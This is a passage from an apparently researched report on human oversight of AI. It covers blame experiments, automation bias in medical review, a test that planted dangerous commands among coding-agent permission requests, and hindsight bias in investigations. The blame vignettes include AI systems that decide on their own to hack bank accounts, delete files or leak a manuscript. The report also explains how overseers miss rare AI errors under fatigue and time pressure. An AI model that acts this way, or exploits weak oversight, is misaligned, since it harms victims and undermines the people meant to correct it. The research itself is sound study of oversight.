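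The difference between the last two columns shows the effect of replacing a human colleague with an AI. It does not show that people hold an employee more responsible than a designer, because participants could not use the slider to assign responsibility to a designer, software vendor or manager. In Study 1, the average for people with an AI teammate was below 50, so they took slightly less responsibility than they gave to the AI.

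People also disagreed more when one teammate was an AI. In the falsification story, scores for the all-human team clustered near the middle, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 11 points, compared with about 23 for the team with an AI. Apparently, many people split responsibility evenly between two humans by default but had no shared rule for a person and a machine.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which gives researchers more freedom to choose the analysis that looks best. However, the effect appeared in all four studies, and the team has published its data, so others can check the results. A larger worry is that every story had the same setting, a bank that processes loans.

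### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

A court cannot simply adopt a volunteer's judgement that an AI system is to blame, because the system is not a legal person and cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked who people blame instead when they have to reassign the AI's share of the blame. They call it "blame leakage" when that share moves to users or victims rather than to the company responsible for the system.

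In their preregistered experiment, 199 American volunteers acted as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories: a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice, an AI-written diet plan that harmed the user's friend, an editor whose AI tool leaked an author's confidential manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business files. Volunteers first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear any legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

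The parties in these stories do not exactly match the usual roles in oversight. The "deployer" is also the designer, because the researchers assume that two companies can settle their shares by contract. The "user" is whoever prompted the AI, which is a different job from checking it. The editor who handed over the manuscript comes closest to an overseer, since checking the text was part of the editor's job.

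Of the 190 volunteers who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 69 (about 36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They were much more likely to do so for the leaked manuscript and the deleted files, which the researchers had written so that the deployer helped cause the harm. Some treated the AI as fairly independent of the company, while others saw it as a product that was partly at fault and blamed the company for how it had trained the system.

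To measure leakage, the researchers needed to define a baseline in which no blame leaked. They illustrate the problem with three volunteers who initially divided the blame for the leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

One possible benchmark, the absolute reference, gives the AI's entire 15 per cent to the deployer. Another, the proportional reference, scales up the other three shares in proportion until they total 100. If *s* is a party's first share and *a* is the AI's, the new share is 100*s*/(100 − *a*). For the user, that is 100 × 35 / 85, or about 41.2 per cent.

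| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First allocation by all three volunteers | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Absolute reference | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Proportional reference | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Second allocation by volunteer A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second allocation by volunteer B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second allocation by volunteer C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Volunteer A gave all of the AI's share to the deployer, so no blame leaked. Volunteer B added 2 points to the victim's share and 6 to the user's. That is a leak of 8 points against the absolute reference but none against the proportional one, because B only rescaled the original shares. Volunteer C added 15 points to the victim's share and 10 to the user's, and reduced the deployer's, so blame leaked on both measures.

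The researchers report two very different totals because of answers like B's. They counted each volunteer's judgement of each story separately, and in 97 of these judgements the volunteer at first gave the AI some fault. Against the absolute reference, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 (73 per cent): to the user in 31, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. Against the proportional reference, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 per cent). The other two judgements were excluded because the volunteer had given the AI all of the fault, which left nothing to rescale. The researchers ignored changes of up to one percentage point, or up to a tenth of the AI's original share if that was larger.

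The right figure depends on the question. If the law should treat an AI system like an employee, whose employer answers for the employee's entire share, then 73 per cent is the proportion of cases in which someone else bears part of the company's liability. Nguyen and colleagues discuss that position without endorsing it. For the psychological question of whether people turn against the user or victim, 27 per cent is the better guide, because a person who keeps everyone's relative share the same has not changed their mind about anybody. Even this lower figure counts shifts in only one direction, so it leaves out people like volunteer A, who gave the deployer more than its proportional share.

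So most of these volunteers did not scapegoat the user or victim. One, who had partly blamed the AI's maker, wrote: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." But in roughly a quarter of the records, some blame shifted to the user or victim, and that could still matter to an injured person. Users usually have less money than companies, and in many places a victim's own share of the fault reduces their compensation.

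The volunteers' percentages mostly seem to reflect what they thought of the facts rather than who they wanted to pay. In the last part of the experiment, the researchers explained some liability rules and provided a calculator that turned each allocation into dollars. Under some of the rules, a tiny change in fault could cross a threshold that decided whether the victim received anything. Among volunteers who had learned such a rule, only 10 of 258 records crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group.

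### What happens when the developer is in the story

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general tendency to blame the human. In the basic story, a person asks an AI system to generate money, and the system does it by hacking bank accounts. British and American volunteers rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily or neither. The researchers varied who chose the crime and then swapped the roles of person and machine.

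| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person orders the hacking and the AI does it | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The person asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the person does it | 86.5 | 57.2 |
| The AI asks for money and the person chooses hacking | 93.8 | 25.3 |

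Volunteers blamed the AI more than the person when the AI had chosen by itself to break the law. They still judged people more harshly than AIs for the same behaviour, and a person who chose to hack scored 93.8, compared with 73.7 for an AI. When both knowingly took part in the crime, volunteers blamed the person more, whether that person gave the order or carried it out.

Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer had failed to run security tests that could have revealed the danger, and the user had given the AI an innocent goal and left it unsupervised. This version roughly compares a negligent designer with a negligent overseer. Volunteers saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. Their ratings of the user were significantly lower than in the story without a developer, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

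In another version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to get ahead of its competitors. A malicious user then ordered the hacking. The user's ratings fell less than in the version with the innocent goal, and the volunteers blamed the user more than the developer. However, they thought the developer had been better able to foresee the harm.

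The user's ratings may have fallen because volunteers thought the developer's negligence partly excused the user, or because they give each party less blame whenever a story contains more parties. A further experiment supports the second explanation. The researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, without adding a developer. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although nothing in the story made the user's conduct better. The comparisons also use separately recruited groups, so differences between the volunteers could account for part of the change.

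Other research found that people hold designers responsible too. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2023) that asked who should pay for harm caused by machines. Respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more. An earlier study of civil juries by Valerie Hans found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals.

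Findings from the wider literature on people and machines are also mixed. Carro and Lagnado list studies in which people assigned more responsibility to AI systems in everyday collaboration, and a healthcare study that found similar blame for humans and machines. In Stuart and Kneer's agricultural experiment, people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation that had made the same decision, but Nguyen and colleagues describe the same experiment as finding relatively similar blame for all three.

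### Why people might blame the person

Avery's explanation is moral capacity, the ability to understand right and wrong and act on it. He builds on an experiment by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, in which a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one. Only the assistant was allowed to. Most people said the professor had caused the shortage, although both had contributed equally. If people look for a wrongdoer when they look for a cause, a machine that cannot do wrong may seem like less of a cause. They would then blame the nearest party who can do wrong, which is often the overseer.

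The bail study gives this some support. On a scale of 0 to 100, volunteers rated the judge's moral capacity at 63.43, the human expert's at 50.49 and the AI's at 17.62. They tended to assign more fault to the parties they rated higher. But Avery measured these ratings without varying them, so he could not show that they caused the difference in fault.

Two other results count against his explanation. Nyilasy and colleagues asked volunteers how much of a mind the teammate had, including whether it could tell right from wrong. The volunteers rated the AI well below the human colleague, but their ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues asked people how far the AI systems they used every day could plan, control themselves or feel pain and pleasure. Their answers were at most weakly related to how much fault they assigned to the AI in the stories.

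Moral capacity also cannot easily explain why Avery's volunteers spared the developers, who are people and can do wrong. Avery suggests that the volunteers may have thought of the AI and its makers as a single thing, or seen a group of engineers as less of a moral actor than one driver. We can't tell from his data which explanation, if either, is correct.

Nyilasy and colleagues prefer an explanation based on perceived autonomy, meaning how free each party seems to choose what to do. In their view, observers assume that the employee had the real discretion because an AI works within limits that other people set. In their second study, volunteers saw the employee as more autonomous when the teammate was an AI. In their statistical model, this perception accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI teammate raised the employee's responsibility, so more than half of the effect has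 some other source. The volunteers also rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have rated the employee as more autonomous to justify an answer they had already given.

Autonomy as an explanation fits the hacking stories well. Volunteers blamed the user when the AI only followed orders, and blamed the AI when it chose the crime. This explanation also suggests that people may blame machines more readily as AI systems do more without instructions. But volunteers blamed an AI that chose both the goal and the method almost the same amount as one that chose only the method, so independence beyond that point may make no further difference.

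Closeness to the harm matters less than the accidents might suggest. A user who ordered the hacking was further from the stolen money than the AI, yet received much more blame. Closeness seems to count mainly when the parties are otherwise alike. When an AI was split into a language model that planned a crime and a tool that moved the money, and the user had not ordered the crime, volunteers rated the tool's blame at 79.3 and the language model's at 69.9.

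In a more general theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, blame for an unintended harm depends on whether someone helped to cause it, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. Nguyen and colleagues tested a simple version by asking volunteers yes-or-no questions about each party. They predicted that a party with both the duty and the ability would receive at least as much fault as a party with only one. In the second allocation, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with about 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random.

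This theory may explain the most about overseers. An organisation that appoints someone to check a system gives that person an explicit duty to prevent harm, and a stop button or a right of refusal makes them look able to do so. Observers can see both facts in a one-paragraph story, but not how tired the overseer was, how many cases were waiting, or how rarely anyone spots this kind of error. Avery's passage about handoffs worked by supplying some of that missing information. By contrast, a short account of a crash rarely says what the designer could have done differently.

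### When the tendency appears

The experiments suggest that people tend to blame a person who had formal control when the machine worked roughly as intended and nobody has pointed to a specific mistake by its designer. They do not show that people always blame the overseer more than the designer. Avery's developers had made no mistake that a reader could identify, and volunteers mostly blamed the driver. Carro and Lagnado told volunteers that a developer had skipped safety tests, and the volunteers saw that developer as a major cause.

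There is better evidence that people hold a person more responsible when that person is paired with a machine than with another human. Avery found this in court, and Nyilasy and colleagues found it repeatedly in a bank. In the hacking stories, too, people judged a person more harshly than an AI for the same act. But this comparison is about how people treat machines, and volunteers may still put plenty of blame on a machine's designer if they have the chance.

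The volunteers in these experiments never judged a detailed case in which the overseer had one second to react and the designer had ignored a known fault. They worked alone, for a small payment, from stories that took a minute or two to read, while a real jury hears evidence for days and argues about it. They all knew that harm had occurred, which can make a decision look worse than it did at the time.

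If the narrower claim is right, the order in which facts come out strongly affects whom people blame. In Tempe, the video of the operator came out long before the full account of Uber's failings. Until then, people following the case were in much the same position as Avery's volunteers. They could judge the driver's conduct but mostly did not know about the company's mistakes.

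## Can an overseer catch the error in the time allowed?

An overseer with a stop button can prevent harm only by noticing the system's error and pressing the button in time. Both are harder when the system is usually right.

### Why a reliable system is hard to check

When a system errs once in a hundred outputs, its overseer goes through long runs of checks without finding an error, and their attention drifts. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that spotting a malfunction takes sustained vigilance, especially when the system has performed flawlessly until then.

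The overseer can also lose track of the task. A person who does it by hand knows how far it has got and what looked odd along the way, but someone who only watches has to piece this together from a display, often just when something has gone wrong. The pilots of Flight 447 had to do this without a reliable airspeed reading and with a stall warning that stopped and started.

Skills fade without practice, and overseers get less practice at judging scans or flying aircraft now that the system does most of the work. Schlicker and colleagues warn that long reliance on a highly accurate AI may erode doctors' diagnostic skills and confidence. A more reliable system may therefore leave its overseer less able to manage on the rare occasions when it fails.

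Overseers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. They may miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error) or adopt a wrong output (a commission error).

Commission errors, in which people follow a system's wrong advice, can be very common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product look credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The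 correct suggestions probably raised accuracy, so these gaps don't show how much the wrong ones lowered it compared with radiologists working alone.

Other research points to a smaller effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis of several kinds of medical task, in which wrong computer advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely.

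Deferring to a reliable machine can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer checks 400 outputs, of which four are wrong. She catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly doubts 5 per cent of the correct outputs. On average she will raise about 22 objections, about 20 of them mistaken. If she learns from experience, she will realise that she is usually wrong when she disagrees with the machine.

In vehicles and aircraft, the overseer may also have to take control. After a handoff, a driver has to notice the alert, look at the road, understand the hazard, choose a response and act. In Tempe, the operator started to steer about a second after looking up, and the car travelled 17 to 20 metres in that time. A driver whose Tesla hands back control less than a second before impact is unlikely to complete all of those steps.

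### What time pressure does to reliance on AI

Most overseers have more than a second to respond, but many have less time than they would like. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, nearly all of them pathologists. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, which laboratories need to know before they run certain genetic tests. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an estimate from a real AI model. A ten-second countdown ran on the screen for half of the images in each round.

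The researchers measured how far each expert had moved towards the AI. If *B* is the expert's estimate alone, *A* is the AI's estimate and *F* is the expert's final answer, reliance is

|*F* − *B*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *B*|).

A score of 0 means that the expert kept the original estimate, and 1 means that the expert adopted the AI's. An expert who first estimated 20 per cent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 per cent and then answered 30 per cent would score 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a modest but statistically reliable rise. Even without any AI, experts might give slightly different answers two weeks apart, so some of the change in their estimates in both conditions may be ordinary inconsistency.

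The researchers counted harmful reliance using a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been on the correct side of the threshold followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. In 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong corrected their answer after seeing the AI's estimate. Even so, the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage on average with AI help.

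There were 19 of these harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference could be chance, and the researchers did not test it statistically. They also note that in real laboratories, the pressure on pathologists comes from the number of specimens waiting, which may affect people differently from a clock on each image.

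The same team analysed these 28 experts' answers in two further papers. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines how readily experts accepted wrong advice that matched their own earlier mistake. Time pressure appeared to make them less likely to do so, even though it increased their reliance on the AI overall. All three papers use data from one experiment, so their agreement about reliance is not independent confirmation.

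A separate group, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, found a larger effect in a simpler task in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). They asked members of the public to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20 per cent. The researchers defined overreliance as the proportion of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed. Some people worked with a timer showing a recommended 60 seconds per alien, although they could take longer.

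| Help from the AI | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 66% | – |
| None | Yes | 44 | 51% | – |
| Advice shown first | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Advice shown first | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

These results come from the second of two experiments, with 316 participants. When the advice came first, the timer nearly halved the time spent on each puzzle and raised overreliance from 41 to 59 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was right more often than not and people saved time by following it. People without AI help became much less accurate when they had to hurry.

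With the timer, people became worse at catching wrong outputs, which is the overseer's job. A manager who looked only at speed and overall accuracy would still conclude that the timer had worked well.

An earlier experiment with 159 people did not find a reliable increase in overreliance. Each person worked both with and without the timer, and people kept hurrying after it was gone. This may have hidden the effect, and it suggests that an overseer who has learned to check quickly may not slow down when the queue gets shorter.

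Older studies of time pressure have conflicting results. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2008 experiment in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and a 2022 experiment in which it reduced that dependence. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to revise their answers usually made them rely on the advice less. Perhaps people in a hurry keep whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own.

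### Doctors and a failing AI

If that explanation is right, asking overseers to form their own view before they see the AI's output should protect them. Schlicker and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in November 2026. They asked 48 participants to each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They told the participants that an AI system had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests.

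In fact the researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that they got worse over time. Nine of the first ten were correct, then six of the next ten, then five, then none. For the last ten sounds they also showed a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and gave an answer, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. All participants could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

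Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten to 58 per cent in the last. Tossing a coin would have scored about 50 per cent. Even in the first block, the participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so anyone who realised this could have scored full marks by reversing its answers.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the recommendation first. The unaided answers of the group that answered first were as accurate in the last block as at the start, so its scores dropped because participants gave up correct answers. They had also become less confident in their unaided answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors questioned themselves before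 they questioned the AI.

Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

The trial has limits. Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline, and the mismatched display makes the last block hard to interpret. A real AI system is unlikely to fall from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. The doctors had no patient to examine or talk to, but they were also free of the queue and time pressure that working doctors usually face.

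Answering first seemed to help Swaroop's puzzle solvers under time pressure, and it is unclear why it failed here. One reason may be that the puzzle solvers could prove the AI wrong by checking its answer against rules on the screen. A doctor who thinks she hears a murmur has no comparable way to check, and she has just learned that a system with a 96 per cent record gave a different answer.

A single doctor also sees too few cases to tell whether a system is failing or has just had a run of hard cases. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice a failure, because they can follow a system's outputs across many patients.

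### Approving a coding agent's commands

Programmers now oversee coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer. In its manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, gives a figure of 97 per cent.

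A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped checking. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, someone has to plant a few and count how many the users reject.

Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 paid participants who believed they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 participants, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among participants who had already answered 50 or more requests, which is consistent with vigilance falling with repetition.

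The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, so programmers may be more careful on real projects. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that people do badly. But the test resembles everyday oversight in one way that the medical experiments do not, because it placed a single dangerous command among routine ones. Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases and Schlicker's doctors in half of theirs, so both groups had more reason to stay suspicious.

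### What a year of checking adds up to

A reviewer who checks 400 items in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, or 63 if she spends an hour on breaks and other duties. If the AI is wrong about 1 per cent of the items and she catches 60 per cent of its errors, an average shift will include four errors, of which she will miss 1.6. Over 220 shifts, she will miss about 350.

The table varies the workload and the catch rate. All the figures are illustrative.

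| Items per shift | Seconds per item | AI errors per shift | Missed per year if she catches 90% | If she catches 60% | If she catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 | 2 | 44 | 176 | 308 |
| 400 | 72 | 4 | 88 | 352 | 616 |
| 800 | 36 | 8 | 176 | 704 | 1,232 |

Doubling an overseer's workload doubles the number of errors she misses, even if she checks just as well. She probably won't, because she has half the time for each item. If her catch rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent when her workload goes from 400 items to 800, she will miss three and a half times as many errors.

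Swaroop's puzzles give a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. People who spent 76 seconds on each puzzle followed 41 per cent of the AI's bad recommendations, and people who spent 41 seconds followed 59 per cent. A reviewer with the slower group's pace and error rate would miss about 340 errors a year. At the faster group's pace and error rate, she would get through nearly twice as many items and miss about 910. If the reviewer with 400 items caught errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, she would miss about 760. None of these rates comes from a reviewer doing this job, so the totals indicate only the possible scale.

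Catching more errors does not remove the problem. At a 60 per cent catch rate, the reviewer has about a one in five chance of missing nothing in a single shift. If she caught 99 per cent of errors, far more than anyone in these experiments, she would still miss about nine a year, and her chance of a perfect year would be about 1 in 6,600. She would need to catch more than 99.9 per cent to have an even chance of a perfect year.

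So a competent reviewer with this workload is almost certain to miss some errors. Her employer can estimate how many before the year begins, but nobody can predict which ones. A single miss is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Catching far fewer errors than colleagues with the same workload and kind of cases would be stronger evidence.

### When overseers do catch errors

Human checking can still catch some errors. Michigan's fraud determinations were wrong much less often when a person took part. The doctors in Schlicker's study did better than the AI in every block after the first, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. The pathologists mostly kept their own view when the AI contradicted them about which side of the threshold a sample fell on. They switched to the AI's side in only 67 of 560 cases.

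Some people are also consistently better than others at catching an AI's errors. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they followed the AI's bad recommendations. With or without the timer, the less reliant group was more accurate than both the AI alone and people who had no AI. This comparison is partly circular, because following fewer bad recommendations raises accuracy. But when the researchers grouped people by their behaviour in the first half of the session, the less reliant group mostly kept its advantage in the second half.

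The overseers who caught errors could all do the task without the AI, and they had the original evidence in front of them, whether an image, a recording or a set of rules. A Cigna doctor who never opens the patient's file lacks that evidence. Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Asking overseers for fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code's users rejected only 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but 39 per cent of plans for a whole piece of work. The higher rate suggests that they were reading the plans, but it doesn't show that they were catching errors, since people can also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach.

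Frequent disagreement can be misleading for the same reason. In a study by Mahdavi (2026), cardiologists rejected an AI tool's recommendations at high and uneven rates, mainly because they thought it could not consider a patient's history, other illnesses and wider circumstances. A doctor who knows the patient may well see what the software has missed. But oversight is good only if doctors reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and a high rejection rate alone doesn't show that they do.

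### Rules that assume the overseer can do it

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that such policies assume abilities people lack. If he is right, requiring a reviewer does not make a faulty system safe, and may lead officials to adopt one they would otherwise have rejected.

The experiments support much of this argument. A reviewer has to notice rare errors, trust her own judgement over a system with a better record, and keep doing both through a long shift. Dratsch's radiologists, Schlicker's doctors and Anthropic's testers all struggled with at least one of these tasks, even though the first two groups had medical training.

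How far the argument holds depends on what oversight is supposed to achieve. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the first standard when the AI was performing at its best and the second when its performance was declining. The half of Swaroop's participants who relied less on the AI met both.

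Green's objection is therefore strongest against rules that treat the reviewer as a sufficient safeguard. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors is worth having if none would be caught otherwise, but a deployer that relies on her needs to know whether she catches 60 per cent or 14. It can find out as Anthropic did, by planting known errors among the routine items and counting how many she catches.

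## How do judgements made afterwards differ from judgements at the time?

An overseer who misses hundreds of errors a year will have to explain only a few of them, usually the ones that hurt somebody. The people asking know which case went wrong and how, but she knew neither when she approved it. This knowledge can distort their judgement. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias makes them rate the same decision as worse because it turned out badly.

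Suppose a reviewer approves a scan that an AI system has marked as clear, and the patient turns out to have cancer. An investigator shows hindsight bias if they overestimate how likely cancer seemed at the time. Another investigator, who accepts that the chance was only 1 in 200, shows outcome bias if they still judge the approval more harshly than an identical one for a patient who stayed healthy.

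### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) asked students in Israel to read short accounts of unfamiliar events. One was a war between British and Gurkha forces in Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome was without knowing the result. Four other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, then made the same estimates. The table gives the English-speaking students' average estimates for the war.

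| Outcome | Students who did not know the result | Students who had read that this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students judged any result more likely once they believed it had happened, even if it differed from the actual result, a British victory. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

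The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers learned to be cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who read that the British won rated this fact's importance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas won.

In two further experiments, Fischhoff gave students tasks closer to an investigator's. In the first, he asked students who had read a result to answer as if they had not. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know the result. In the second, he asked students to guess the answers of people who had not known the result. Students who had read a result guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who had not. An investigator who asks what a reasonable overseer would have foreseen faces much the same task.

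Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one success, with 890 people in 2021, and two failures, one of them in 2025. But the case for hindsight bias rests on more than one paper. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review essay, cites two analyses, one of 95 studies and one of 122, the larger of which concluded that the bias occurs under some conditions. The effect also has limits, as only about 2 per cent of Fischhoff's students who had read a result said that it had been certain.

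### Outcome bias

Fischhoff's students had a possible excuse, because learning that the Gurkhas lost may have told them something about how strong the Gurkhas were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, removed this excuse by telling people the probabilities.

In their first experiment, 20 American students read about a 55-year-old man with heart disease. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

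Each student rated both versions, some way apart in the questionnaire, and many said they had remembered and repeated their first answer. This probably made the effect look smaller. Near the end, the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias.

The students may have suspected that the doctor knew something they did not, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble about 10 points higher when it won. In a third test, people imagined that another student's choices between two decks of cards had won both players either $20 every time or nothing. When the choices won money, 18 people became more willing to let that student choose for them again and 1 became less willing.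 When the choices won nothing, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people and again found the bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a version of the heart operation. Respondents rated the doctor's decision lower when the patient died (0.88 on average) than when the operation succeeded (1.66). A score of 1 means that the decision was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, so even when the patient died, people on average did not think the decision was wrong.

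### When the rating decides who was at fault

For someone under investigation, the most important question is whether the outcome changes the verdict from acceptable to unacceptable. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested this with 112 practising anaesthetists, using 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and an altered version of each. The altered version described identical care but changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, or a permanent injury to a temporary one.

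The proportion of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the case summary described the injury as permanent instead of temporary, and rose by 28 points for the opposite change. So the outcome affected reviewers' judgements despite their professional experience. Some of this effect may have been reasonable inference, because a reviewer could take a permanent injury as a sign that the team had reacted more slowly than the summary suggested.

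Under the test used in many American negligence cases, a defendant should have taken a precaution if its cost, *B*, was less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*. The court is supposed to use the probability as it looked beforehand. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) examined whether people can do this.

In one experiment, 76 student volunteers listened to a half-hour recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river in winter and raise the bridge if a flood threatened. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent. One group heard the evidence as a planning committee, before any flood, and 6 of its 25 members (24 per cent) voted to hire the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence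 presented as a trial, after a barge had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery, and 29 of the 51 (57 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring an operator.

The volunteers were students who decided alone and weren't told that the bakery had to prove its case, so a real jury might be less harsh. Kamin and Rachlinski also note that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If so, the planning committee was too relaxed and the mock jurors were closer to the truth. The experiment can't establish which group's judgement was right.

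The precaution the city went without was itself a kind of overseer. A deployer that decides not to pay for a second reviewer is in a similar position, and a jury may judge that decision just as harshly after an accident. Hindsight therefore biases people against whoever made the decision they are examining, not just against overseers. Investigators often start with the overseer's decision.

### Tumours on old scans

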